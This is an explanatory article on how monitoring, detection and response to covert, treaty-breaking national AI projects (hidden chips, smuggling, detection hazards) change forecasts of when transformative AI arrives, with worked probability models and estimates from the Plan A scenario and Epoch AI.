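# How monitoring and detection of covert AI projects affect the timing and probability of transformative AI

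## What a covert AI project is and why it matters for forecasts

A covert AI project is AI development that breaks an agreement or rule and that its organisers hide from the people who monitor compliance. The idea comes up mostly in debates about international agreements to slow or cap AI. Supporters of such agreements want more time to prepare because they expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, to arrive before governments and researchers are ready. The standard worry is cheating. If the United States and China both agreed to stop at some level of capability and one of them carried on in secret, the agreement might delay transformative AI much less than it seemed to, and the cheating country could develop it first.

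How long an agreement delays transformative AI depends on how much computing power a covert project can hide, how fast the project advances with it, when someone detects the project, and what happens after that. A forecast of AI timelines under an agreement needs an estimate of each, and of how likely anyone is to cheat.

### Chips, compute and algorithms

Developers train an AI model by having a computer repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside it until the model performs well on a large body of data. They do this on AI chips, which are processors that carry out many multiplications in parallel. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), where 1 H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A chip twice as fast counts as 2 H100e.

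The amount of computation in a training run has its own unit, the floating-point operation or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 of these per second at the precision common in training, though real runs achieve only part of that. Take an invented project with 100,000 H100e, running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of full speed:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

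With 10,000 H100e the same total takes 1,000 days. So a small hidden stock of chips can in principle do what a big one does, only later, and this is why the size of the stock turns into a question about dates. (The final training run is also only part of the bill. Researchers need chips for experiments, and for running the AI systems that increasingly help them.)

Algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed to reach a given capability. If new methods halved the requirement every year, which is again an invented rate, then after three years 10,000 chips could do work that would have taken 80,000 at the start. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that once this progress makes academic-grade hardware enough to train a dangerous AI, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and agreements that rely on checking stop working.

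Until then, chips are the part of AI development that outsiders can most easily count, because they are physical objects that few factories can make. The UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Monitors can therefore hope to separate declared compute, whose location and owner they know, from undeclared compute. The brief cautions that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside verification.

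### What does not count

A covert AI project is one that breaks a rule and is hidden. AI companies keep much of their research secret, mostly lawfully. Axios' *First look*, a news report on a proposal to slow AI down, quotes the proposal's criticism of companies for "racing each other in secrecy". Such a race may be dangerous, but a company in it that breaks no rule is not running a covert project. The same secrecy would make a project covert if a government required the company to disclose the work.

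Forbidden work inside a declared data centre is closer to a covert project, and is covert in a broad sense, because it breaks the rule and its organisers hide it. It needs separate treatment because the monitors already know where the chips are and have to work out what they are being used for. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work on site, question employees and examine hardware by hand, and argues that an unapproved training run would then be extremely hard to carry out unnoticed. That may well be right about buildings the inspectors can enter, but these inspections give little assurance about buildings they don't know exist, which are the harder problem for forecasts.

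Chip smuggling causes the most confusion, partly because it is the only thing in this area that has been estimated numerically. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

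Smugglers brought in those chips in breach of American export rules, but the owners may use them mostly for ordinary purposes, such as running a chatbot or doing university research. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government or the defence industry. Those ties are a reason for suspicion, but 56 chips are too few to train a frontier model. The 660,000 figure is therefore evidence that large numbers of chips can go where the authorities do not want them, not an estimate of a covert project's size. If an agreement came into force and the owners of smuggled chips failed to declare them, those chips could be used in a covert project.

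### Why limits change the forecast

Forecasters express their views about AI as a timeline distribution, which gives the probability that some milestone has arrived by each date. The curve need not reach 100%. If a forecaster sees a 20% chance that transformative AI never arrives, because it proves infeasible, civilisation collapses, or governments ban it permanently, the curve levels off at 80%. If "never" gets more than half the probability, the distribution has no median date. An agreement can shift the curve to later dates, lower the level at which it flattens out, or both.

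The world gets transformative AI when the first project succeeds, whichever project that is. If open and hidden projects succeeded or failed independently, the probability that at least one had succeeded by a given date would be

1 − (1 − chance for open projects) × (1 − chance for hidden projects).

Invented numbers show how much depends on whether limits exist:

| | Open projects succeed by 2035 | A hidden project succeeds by 2035 | At least one succeeds by 2035 |
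| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limits | 70% | 5% | 71.5% |
| Agreed cap | 2% | 5% | 6.9% |

Without limits, the hidden project adds 1.5 percentage points to an already high forecast. Developers have little reason to hide in that case, and an open project with far more chips will probably reach transformative AI first. Under the cap, the same 5% makes up most of the total. Doubling it to 10% raises the forecast without limits from 71.5% to 73%, and the forecast under the cap from 6.9% to 11.8%.

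The independence assumption is false because a covert project can copy methods from open research (algorithmic leakage), so a cap that slows open research also slows the covert project. The 2% for open projects may also be too low, since agreements can collapse. Astral Codex Ten ranks collapse as the biggest danger of a long slowdown and hidden chips second, and points to New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. A country that openly leaves an agreement is not running a covert project, but it may reach transformative AI sooner than a covert project would.

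A forecaster who thinks an agreement is very unlikely can therefore nearly ignore covert projects when predicting a date for transformative AI, but a government deciding whether to sign an agreement has to take them into account.

### Limits in force in December 2026

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China has announced an agreement that caps AI development or lets either country inspect the other's data centres. The existing arrangements are weaker. In September, President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim for board reviews by 31 January 2027,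 according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Washington and Beijing also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI in September, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and the quoted passages mention neither limits nor inspections. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA's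 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be...* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

### Plan A

No cap is in force, so there is no record of cheating to learn from. Models of covert projects describe proposed agreements instead. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The team treats secret national projects as a common objection that it has to answer.

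The most detailed public scenario that models covert projects is "AI 2040: Plan A", published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group. Its six authors, who include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them into data centres that each side can audit. Each country still regulates its own companies, but everyone can verify what the others are doing, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan. Both countries then raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate, and pause in the mid-2030s at AI around the level of top human experts. The scenario assumes that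 China hides as many chips as it can, estimated at about 1.5% of its total.

The scenario's date of 2040 is for superintelligence, and transformative AI comes earlier. By the mid-2030s, monitored AI systems can already do most white-collar jobs, and the economy is growing at double-digit or even triple-digit annual rates. That is transformative AI by any ordinary definition, and it arrives through declared data centres with the approval of both governments. The covert project therefore threatens to bring forward superintelligence rather than transformative AI.

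The hidden chips also affect the scenario even if no covert project succeeds. The authors calculate that a project on that small share of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Astral Codex Ten treats this as one reason to finish the work of the slowdown within that period. The estimate of what a covert project could do therefore limits how long everyone else can wait. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* calls the authors' modelling of covert projects a "current best guess".

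### From the decision to cheat to the response

A covert project can bring AI forward only by getting through a series of steps, and monitoring acts on each of them differently.

Before starting a covert AI project, a government or company has to judge that the benefits are worth the risk. That judgement depends on the monitoring regime, meaning the rules, inspections, intelligence gathering and penalties the project would face. Monitoring can therefore prevent such projects without catching anyone, if it persuades potential cheats that they would be caught.

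The project then needs hidden compute. If an agreement tracks new chips from the factory, a covert project has to rely mostly on chips that the first count missed. Those chips age while the declared stock grows. Using more hidden chips speeds up the work but also gives monitors more to find.

A covert project's progress can be measured by catch-up time, which is how long a cheating follower needs to reach the frontier at which the leader has paused. Leakage shortens catch-up time, which creates an awkward choice in Plan A. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work. But a covert project could use the published methods too. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that free publication would probably lead to an algorithm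 efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Another doubted this, estimating that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of computing power. If the first reader is right, counting chips gains only a few years. If the second is right, openness adds little risk, because a small project could not find most of the improvements itself or make much use of them.

A covert project risks detection for as long as it runs. Modellers express this risk as a detection hazard, the rate per year at which undetected projects are discovered. At a constant hazard of 0.1, monitors would find roughly one in ten of the remaining undetected projects each year.

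The response lag is the time from detecting a covert project to an action that stops or offsets it. Suppose, with invented dates, that a project starts in January 2030 and needs eight years to succeed, and that governments take eighteen months to agree on a response and carry it out. If monitors find the project in January 2035, the response takes effect in mid-2036 and the project fails. If they find it in January 2037, a year before it succeeds, the response comes six months too late.

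## How detection enters the probability of success by a given date

The project that starts in 2030, needs eight years and faces an eighteen-month response must finish before that response takes effect.

Suppose the project needs T years if nobody disturbs it, and the response lag is L years. Monitors then have T − L years to find the project in time, which we can call its exposed years. In this example there are 6.5. If T is shorter than L, the project has no exposed years and succeeds even if monitors find it on its first day.

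### A project of known length

Suppose the detection hazard, h, stays at 0.1 per year. The chance of discovery in any one month is then about 0.1/12, or 0.8%, and the chance of lasting n months undiscovered is about (1 − 0.1/12)^n. Cutting the months into ever shorter intervals turns this into an exponential. Since the project succeeds if it lasts T − L years undiscovered,

P(success) = exp(−h(T − L)) when T is longer than L.

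For the project that starts in 2030 this gives exp(−0.65), or 52%. With a response lag of one year, and other inputs that are also invented, the formula gives:

| Time the project needs | Success at h = 0.1 | Success at h = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 82% | 55% |
| 10 years | 41% | 7% |

Tripling the hazard removes about a third of the fast project's chance of success and five sixths of the slow one's. Each exposed year at the higher hazard multiplies the chance of success by an extra exp(−0.2), or 0.82, and the fast project has two such years while the slow one has nine. So detection matters most when the project is slow, and anything that speeds up a covert project also reduces the effect of monitoring. In the discussion under *additional research for plan a*, a Plan A co-author wrote that covert projects are "much more worrying" if the slowdown begins once AI can automate machine-learning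 engineering, or later. Under the formula, one reason is that a project that starts with better AI has less left to do, so monitors have fewer years to find it.

Tripling the detection hazard from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the probability of success by 27 percentage points for a three-year project and by 38 points for a project of six and a half years. The drop is only 15 points for a twenty-year project, because monitors would probably have caught it even at the lower hazard.

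All of this assumes that monitors are as likely to find the project in its ninth year as in its first. If the hazard changes over time, h(T − L) must be replaced by the total hazard accumulated over the exposed years. Suppose monitors have a 40% chance of detecting the project when its organisers divert chips, and no chance afterwards. The project then succeeds 60% of the time whether it needs three years or ten, because taking longer gives monitors no new chances to find it.

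### Yearly and cumulative probabilities

A hazard of 0.1 per year means a 9.5% chance of discovery in one year and a 59% chance over nine years. At 0.3, the chances are 26% and 93%. Unlike a probability, a hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate. At a hazard of 1.2 per year, monitors have a 70% chance of finding the project within a year and take ten months on average to find it.

People who estimate the odds of detection often give a percentage without saying what period it covers, and the period can matter more than the percentage. For example, a hypothetical expert might give monitors a 70% chance of finding a covert project. A three-year project with a one-year response lag would succeed 9% of the time if that chance is per year, and 79% of the time if it is over ten years.

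*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause agreed between a leading AI power and a follower, uses the same exponential formula with time in months. In the main example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, and the leader can respond at once, so the follower is exposed to detection for all 12 months. The detection rate is 0.0319 per month, which gives a 3% chance of detection in any month and 32% over the whole period, so the follower's secret advance succeeds 68% of the time. Monitors would need about 31 months on average to find it. Gan derives the rate as the lowest that makes cheating unattractive under the model's assumed payoffs, which is a much weaker requirement than catching cheating most of the time.

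Gan notes that the formula also gives the minimum rate of discovery needed to hold the chance of success at or below a tolerated level β, which is ln(1/β) divided by the exposed time. For β = 10% and a one-year lag, the required rate is 0.26 per year for a ten-year project, or a 23% chance of discovery each year. For a three-year project it is 1.15 per year, or a 68% chance each year. A monitoring system that is adequate for slow projects may therefore fall far short for fast ones.

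### When the project's length is uncertain

Nobody knows T in advance. A forecaster can at most give a distribution for it, with a density f(s) that describes how likely an undisturbed project is to finish around time s. Each possible finishing time then has its own chance of surviving the monitors, and the forecaster adds them up to the date of interest, t:

P(success by t) = ∫₀ᵗ f(s) × exp(−h × max(s − L, 0)) ds

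Here t is the number of years since the project started. The exponential is the probability that no response has taken effect by time s. It equals 1 until s exceeds the response lag.

Medical statisticians call two outcomes competing risks when either one prevents the other. In a study of deaths from cancer, for example, a patient who dies of heart disease can no longer die of cancer. *Competing risks and the clinical community* represents competing risks as one starting state with two permanent end states. For a covert project, the starting state is a project still at work, and the end states are success and a response that stops it.

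The probability of ending in a particular state by a given time is the cumulative incidence of that outcome. *Cause-specific hazards of antiretroviral therapy programmatic adherence, defaulting and mortality*, a study of HIV patients, gives the standard formula:

F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) × g(u) du

S(u) is the probability that neither outcome has happened by time u, and g(u) is the rate at which the outcome of interest then occurs. This is the same integral in a different form. If g(u) is the rate at which unfinished, undisturbed projects finish, then f(u) is g(u) times the probability that an undisturbed project is still unfinished. Multiplying f(u) by the probability that no response has taken effect gives S(u) × g(u).

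With a handful of possible lengths the integral becomes a sum. Let an invented project have a 20% chance of needing 3 years, a 30% chance of needing 6, a 30% chance of needing 10 and a 20% chance of needing 20, with a response lag of one year as before:

| Years since start | Success with no monitoring | Success at h = 0.1 | Success at h = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 20% | 16% | 11% |
| 6 | 50% | 35% | 18% |
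| 10 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| 20 | 100% | 50% | 20% |

At the higher hazard, the curve is nearly flat after year 6. More than half of the remaining chance of success comes from the case where the project needs only 3 years, which had an initial probability of one in five. Monitoring is more likely to stop slow projects than fast ones, so covert success becomes rarer and tends to come earlier when it happens. A forecaster who puts the mean length of 9.4 years into the simple formula misses this effect and gets 8% instead of the correct 20%.

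Using the "no monitoring" column as a forecast would be a mistake that medical researchers know well. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* warns that the common method of treating patients lost to a competing event as if they had merely dropped out of the study gives the probability of the event being studied in an ideal world where the competing event does not exist. An estimate of a covert project's speed based on its chips and methods likewise assumes that nobody stops the project, so forecasters should adjust for the chance that somebody does before using it in a timeline forecast. Ignoring the chance that projects finish first would similarly overstate the share of projects that governments stop. At a hazard of 0.3, monitors would find 95% of projects that all stayed active for ten years, but in the example above governments eventually stop only 80%, because some projects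 finish first.

### Delay and prevention

In the two-clock model, a response ends the project for good, so monitoring flattens the curve without shifting it to the right. Real responses may only delay a project. Suppose a response delays a ten-year project by five years, and nobody responds again. At a hazard of 0.1, the project has a 41% chance of success by year 10 whether a response would delay it or end it, so a forecast that stops at year 10 is the same in both cases. By year 15, the chance is 100% if a response only delays the project, but still 41% if a response ends it.

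Restrictions on chips can also delay a covert project without anyone having found it. If they stretch the work from six years to ten, an unmonitored project still succeeds, only later. With monitors looking for it at a hazard of 0.1, its chance of success falls from 61% to 41%, because it now has four more exposed years. Some of the delay has turned into prevention. (Neither delay nor prevention closes the other routes to transformative AI, such as the collapse of the agreement.)

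### From an attempt to a forecast

The probabilities so far assume that someone starts a covert project. If there is a 20% chance of that, the unconditional probabilities of success are a fifth as large. For the ten-year project they are 8% at the lower hazard and 1% at the higher, and for the three-year project they are 16% and 11%. Tripling the hazard lowers the ten-year project's chance of success by 34 points if the project is started, but lowers the overall forecast by about 7 points.

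A flat 20% leaves out when the attempt begins. A model of secret nuclear weapons programmes handles this by letting attempts arrive at a rate. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, set the rate at 0.05 per year, on the reasoning that about ten technologically advanced states could build a bomb and each has a 0.5% chance per year of secretly starting to. They multiply the attempt rate at each moment, λ(t), by the probability that an attempt would escape detection, and add up over a planning period of Y years:

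R = ∫₀^Y λ(t) × [1 − P(detection at t)] dt

R is the expected number of undetected attempts, and it can be greater than 1. If attempts arrive independently, the probability of at least one is 1 − exp(−R). In the scenario where technology that helps proliferators improves fastest, Allison and Herzog get an R of 0.40 over ten years, which gives a probability of 33%. When they also assume that weaker detection makes attempts up to four times as frequent, R rises to 1.44 and the probability to 76%. If would-be cheats respond that strongly to their chances of being caught, multiplying by a fixed 20% leaves out much of monitoring's effect.

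The historical support for the rate of 0.05 is thin. Allison and Herzog count four clandestine nuclear efforts that came to light between 1991 and 2024, leave out the two of these that began before 1991, and arrive at 0.06 per year. This count omits any programmes that were never discovered, so it may understate the true rate of attempts.

The nuclear model also gives each attempt a single probability of detection and omits project length and response lag, both of which are needed to forecast success by a given date. Suppose covert AI projects start at a rate of 0.05 per year, each needs three years, and the detection hazard is 0.1 per year with a one-year response lag. Each project given enough time then has an 82% chance of success. Over a ten-year period, only projects that start in the first seven years can finish, so the expected number of successes is 0.05 × 7 × 0.82, or 0.29, and the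 probability of at least one is 25%. The expected number of attempts over the ten years is 0.5, which gives a 39% chance of at least one. Multiplying that by the 82% chance of success gives 32%, which is too high because it counts projects that start too late to finish.

### When the response can fail

The simple formula assumes that every response in time stops the project. If only 70% of them do, the probability of success becomes

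0.3 + 0.7 × exp(−h(T − L)).

For the ten-year project, this gives a 58% chance of success at a hazard of 0.1 and 35% at 0.3, compared with 41% and 7% when responses are reliable. Even if monitors found every project on its first day, the chance of success would still be 30%. With a 20% chance of an attempt, that contributes 6 percentage points to the overall forecast that better detection cannot remove.

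At a hazard of 0.3, improving the response therefore helps more than improving detection. Raising the reliability of the response from 70% to 90% cuts the ten-year project's chance of success from 35% to 16%, while perfect detection with the old response would cut it only to 30%. A second try at stopping the project might also help. With perfect detection, it would cut the chance of success from 30% to 9% if the two tries failed independently, but a government that held back the first time for fear of starting a war would probably hold back again.

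The probability of detection can also have a floor, which limits a project's chance of success. Allison and Herzog never let this probability fall below 10%, because some chance of exposure always remains. They report that raising the floor to 15% halves the expected number of undetected attempts in the scenarios with the fastest technological growth. This is hard to reconcile with their published formula, in which the change multiplies the probability of escape by 0.85 instead of 0.90 and so lowers the expected number by about 6%. A small residual chance of detection has a much larger effect in the two-clock model if it recurs every year. An annual hazard of 0.1 stops more than half of all projects over nine years of exposure.

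### The error of using an average hazard

Forecasters don't know h either. Suppose they think monitoring is equally likely to barely work, with a hazard of 0.02, or to work well, with a hazard of 0.4. The average hazard is 0.21, which would give a 15% chance of success over nine exposed years.

The project's probability of success is 43%, the average of 84% if monitoring barely works and 3% if it works well. The forecaster has to average these probabilities rather than the hazards, because the project will face one of the two hazards and never their average. The exponential curve is steep at low hazards and flat at high ones, because extra detection barely lowers the probability of success once monitors are almost certain to find the project. Good monitoring in one case therefore can't make up for poor monitoring in the other.

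With the same inputs, doubling the higher hazard from 0.4 to 0.8 nearly doubles the average hazard but lowers the chance of success only from 43% to 42%. Raising the lower hazard from 0.02 to 0.1 increases the average much less, yet it cuts the chance of success from 43% to 22%. Money is therefore better spent on addressing a possible large blind spot in monitoring than on improving monitoring that already works well.

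Using the average hazard causes a large error when a project that is hard to find in its first year remains hard to find. If the hazard instead switched at random between 0.02 and 0.4 every year, a well-hidden project would have to be lucky again each year. The chance of success over nine years would then be 18%, close to the figure from the average hazard. The error also takes time to build up. A three-year project with two exposed years succeeds 71% of the time under the lasting uncertainty, compared with 66% under the average hazard.

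Medical statisticians meet this problem when patients differ in ways that nobody has measured. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* describes a hypothetical trial in which half the patients carry an undiscovered genetic risk factor. Untreated carriers die at a constant rate of 0.5 and other untreated patients at a constant rate of 0.1. Because carriers die sooner, low-risk patients make up a growing share of the survivors, and the untreated group's death rate falls from 0.3 towards 0.1 although no individual's rate has changed. *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* gives the general result that the average frailty, or individual susceptibility, of survivors normally falls over time.

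Covert projects would behave the same way. With hazards of 0.02 and 0.4, the average hazard among projects that monitors have not yet found starts at 0.21, falls to 0.11 after three years and reaches 0.03 after nine. Discoveries would become rarer in later years because monitors had already found the easy projects, but an analyst might think the monitors had become worse at their job. The same arithmetic determines what monitors can conclude from finding nothing.

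### When faster projects are easier to see

The integral for success by a given date is written as if a project's length and its chance of being detected were independent, but they are probably related, since extra chips both speed up the work and give monitors more to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, concludes that unconcealed facilities are mostly detectable down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents and much harder to detect below that.

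Take invented projects of which half need 3 years and half need 10, and of which half face a hazard of 0.1 and half a hazard of 0.3. The response lag is again one year. Whether the faster projects are also the more visible ones changes the forecast like this:

| | Success by year 3 | Success by year 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed and visibility unrelated | 34% | 46% |
| Every fast project at 0.3, every slow one at 0.1 | 27% | 48% |

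The correlation makes early success less likely because monitors more easily find the projects that could finish early. Slow projects are harder to find and so more likely to succeed, and by year 10 the total probability of success is slightly higher than it would be without the correlation. A forecaster who ignored the correlation would expect covert success too soon but would get its eventual probability about right.

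Stronger monitoring changes the second half of that result. With detection hazards of 0.3 and 1 instead of 0.1 and 0.3, the correlation lowers the total probability of success by year 10 from 19% to 10%. Slow projects now almost always fail, so most successes have to come from projects that are fast and hard to detect, which the correlation rules out.

The organisers can choose the size of their project. In Gan's baseline, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research at a given level of capability, so a ten-year project that quadruples its chips needs five years. If its hazard also quadruples, from 0.1 to 0.4, its chance of success drops from 41% to 20%, and the organisers would do better to stay small. If the hazard only doubles, the chance rises to 45%, and they would do better to grow. Organisers who need to succeed within six years have to run the larger project whatever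 the hazard, because the smaller one can't finish in time even if nobody detects it.

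## How much computing power could be hidden

A government that wants to run a covert project may find it easier to get buildings than chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 AI chips each if it already had the chips. Monitors should therefore track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on searching for data centres. If that is right, the size of a covert project depends mainly on how many chips its organisers can keep monitors from counting.

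### Plan A's estimate

In a supplement on covert projects, the AI Futures Project estimated for Plan A how much computing power could be hidden. The figures in circulation come from that supplement, as quoted by its authors and readers, and they don't all measure the same thing.

The main estimate assumes that China begins a competent effort to divert chips one year before the deal, and that the United States carries out its side competently too. China could then hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute when the deal starts without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval, so it leaves a one in five chance that the true share is outside it. American officials might well suspect something at 1%, and China could take more than 1.4% if it didn't mind being caught. The estimate doesn't cover how likely China is to try.

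In the comments on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement, a co-author said the covert project in one branch of the scenario has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, out of about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Elsewhere, a reader cited a median of 1.5 million, and an author replied that this figure did not account for detection. In its discussion of the plan, Astral Codex Ten reports that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

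To compare these, we need to know how much of the world's compute China has. By Epoch AI's estimates, the chips smuggled into China through 2025 made up about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's, so China had about 9% of the total. If that share still holds when the world has 200 million H100e, China has 18 million, and the figures convert as follows:

| Hidden compute | H100e | Share of China's compute |
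| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% of the world's compute | 200,000 | 1.1% |
| 1.5% of China's compute | 270,000 | 1.5% |
| Covert project in the scenario's branch | 500,000 | 2.8% |
| Median before accounting for detection | 1.5 million | 8.3% |
| 1.4% of the world's compute | 2.8 million | 16% |
| 1.5% of the world's compute | 3 million | 17% |

The missing 1.5% appears twice because Astral Codex Ten applies it both to all existing chips and to China's own chips. The worldwide amount is eleven times larger and nearly matches the top of the 80% interval. It also fits the blog's statement that "at least" 98.5% of chips would be under inspection, so 1.5% is close to a worst case. A forecaster who took the worldwide amount as the expected one would give the covert project six times as many chips as the scenario's branch does.

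The median of 1.5 million is harder to explain. The middle of the interval from 0.1% to 1.4% on a logarithmic scale is about 0.4%, or 750,000 H100e out of 200 million. A median of 1.5 million would fit if the world's stock had doubled to 400 million by the time the deal began. The remark about detection may mean that monitors would catch some of the larger diversions, leaving smaller projects like the one in the branch, but the author's reply is too short to be sure.

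Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. This figure describes where chips are and does not measure how many a government could hide. Much of the other 1% presumably belongs to universities and small firms with no reason to hide it, and a government could remove chips from a large data centre before declaring it.

All of Plan A's numbers assume that the United States carries out the plan competently, which may be the least certain part of the estimate. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that the plan goes from immature prototypes to near-total accounting of the world's compute in about three years. By the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and the integrity of reporting has not started or is not on track. Friedman also objects to calling the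 system "trustless", since each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration of what it owns. A forecaster who shares these doubts needs a higher estimate of hidden compute for the case where the count goes badly, and a probability for that case.

*How to Catch a GPU* roughly estimates that, of the 20.2 million AI chips produced, analysts can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them and could probably trace much of the rest. That would leave about a million chips, or 5%, unaccounted for. This share is more than three times the top of Plan A's interval. The study uses the million as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is probably too high in one respect, because no single government is likely to have all of those chips. But it also assumes that the traced chips stay where they are, and a government could order a company to hand some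 over. Purchase records from 2025 will therefore be little help in 2029 unless someone checks that the buyers still have the chips.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Estimates of chip smuggling are a rough check on Plan A's numbers. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 smuggled H100e combines two calculations, one based on chips that left legal supply chains and the other on the market for banned chips inside China.

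Epoch AI collected smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025 that cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Two cases account for nearly 90% of this. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100e. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could catalogue only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 come to about 111,000 H100e. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

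Journalists and prosecutors don't find every case, so Epoch AI scales the total up. It assumes they have found about a quarter of all diverted compute, with a 90% interval from 10% to 80% (a footnote gives the upper end as 60%). Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew on detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It set the rate higher than for some other illicit trade because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Dividing 282,000 by a quarter gives 1.1 million, but the median from this calculation is only about 530,000 because the model also discounts for false allegations and for chips that never arrived.

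The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then raises the total to include buyers who arrange their own imports, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom reporters could find. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

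Epoch AI combines the two calculations by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the first. This narrows the range, as the report acknowledges, because a high draw from one calculation is often averaged with a lower draw from the other. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is above the lower bound of either calculation. Averaging makes sense if both methods are roughly right and their errors are unrelated. A forecaster who thinks one of them is right but doesn't know which should use a wider range.

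Earlier estimates are lower than Epoch AI's but compatible with it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. That figure is now mostly out of date, since Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker support than it seems, because ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers in 2024 from CNAS.

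C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At $25,000 per chip, roughly the price in one of Epoch AI's cases, that would buy about 540 H100s, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate. Megaspeed's imports over a similar period came to $4.6 billion. The total therefore depends far more on a few very large operations than on the many small ones, and one undetected large operation could change it considerably.

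### From smuggling to cheating on a treaty

At 3% of the world's compute, the smuggled chips are more than double the top of Plan A's interval. The estimate could still be right, because the world's stock is growing fast. Going by Epoch AI's figures, it was about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, and in the scenario it slightly more than doubles every year, reaching 200 million by 2029. By then the 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips would be only 0.3% of the total, but that is still more than the covert project has in the scenario's branch. If the smuggled chips all kept working and the Chinese government could gather them without declaring them, they would be enough for that project with no further diversion.

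The government would find this difficult because the chips are scattered among many buyers. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, many of them selling dozens of chips a month, and one seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Sellers can advertise because the trade is legal in China, but a treaty would oblige the Chinese government to suppress it, or at least appear to. A treaty could also provide inspectors and factory records, which export controls lack. For these reasons, the smuggling figures may overstate how much a country could hide under a treaty.

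These estimates may also understate how much computing power could be hidden. Smugglers have to get chips across a border, but a government can divert chips already in the country, including those it bought legally or made at home. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 excludes these legally bought and domestic chips, which make up about two thirds of China's compute. A government also doesn't need to advertise for customers, and Epoch AI notes that reporters find it much harder to learn about schemes that stay inside one organisation. Outsiders could therefore find far less than the assumed quarter of the chips diverted to a state programme.

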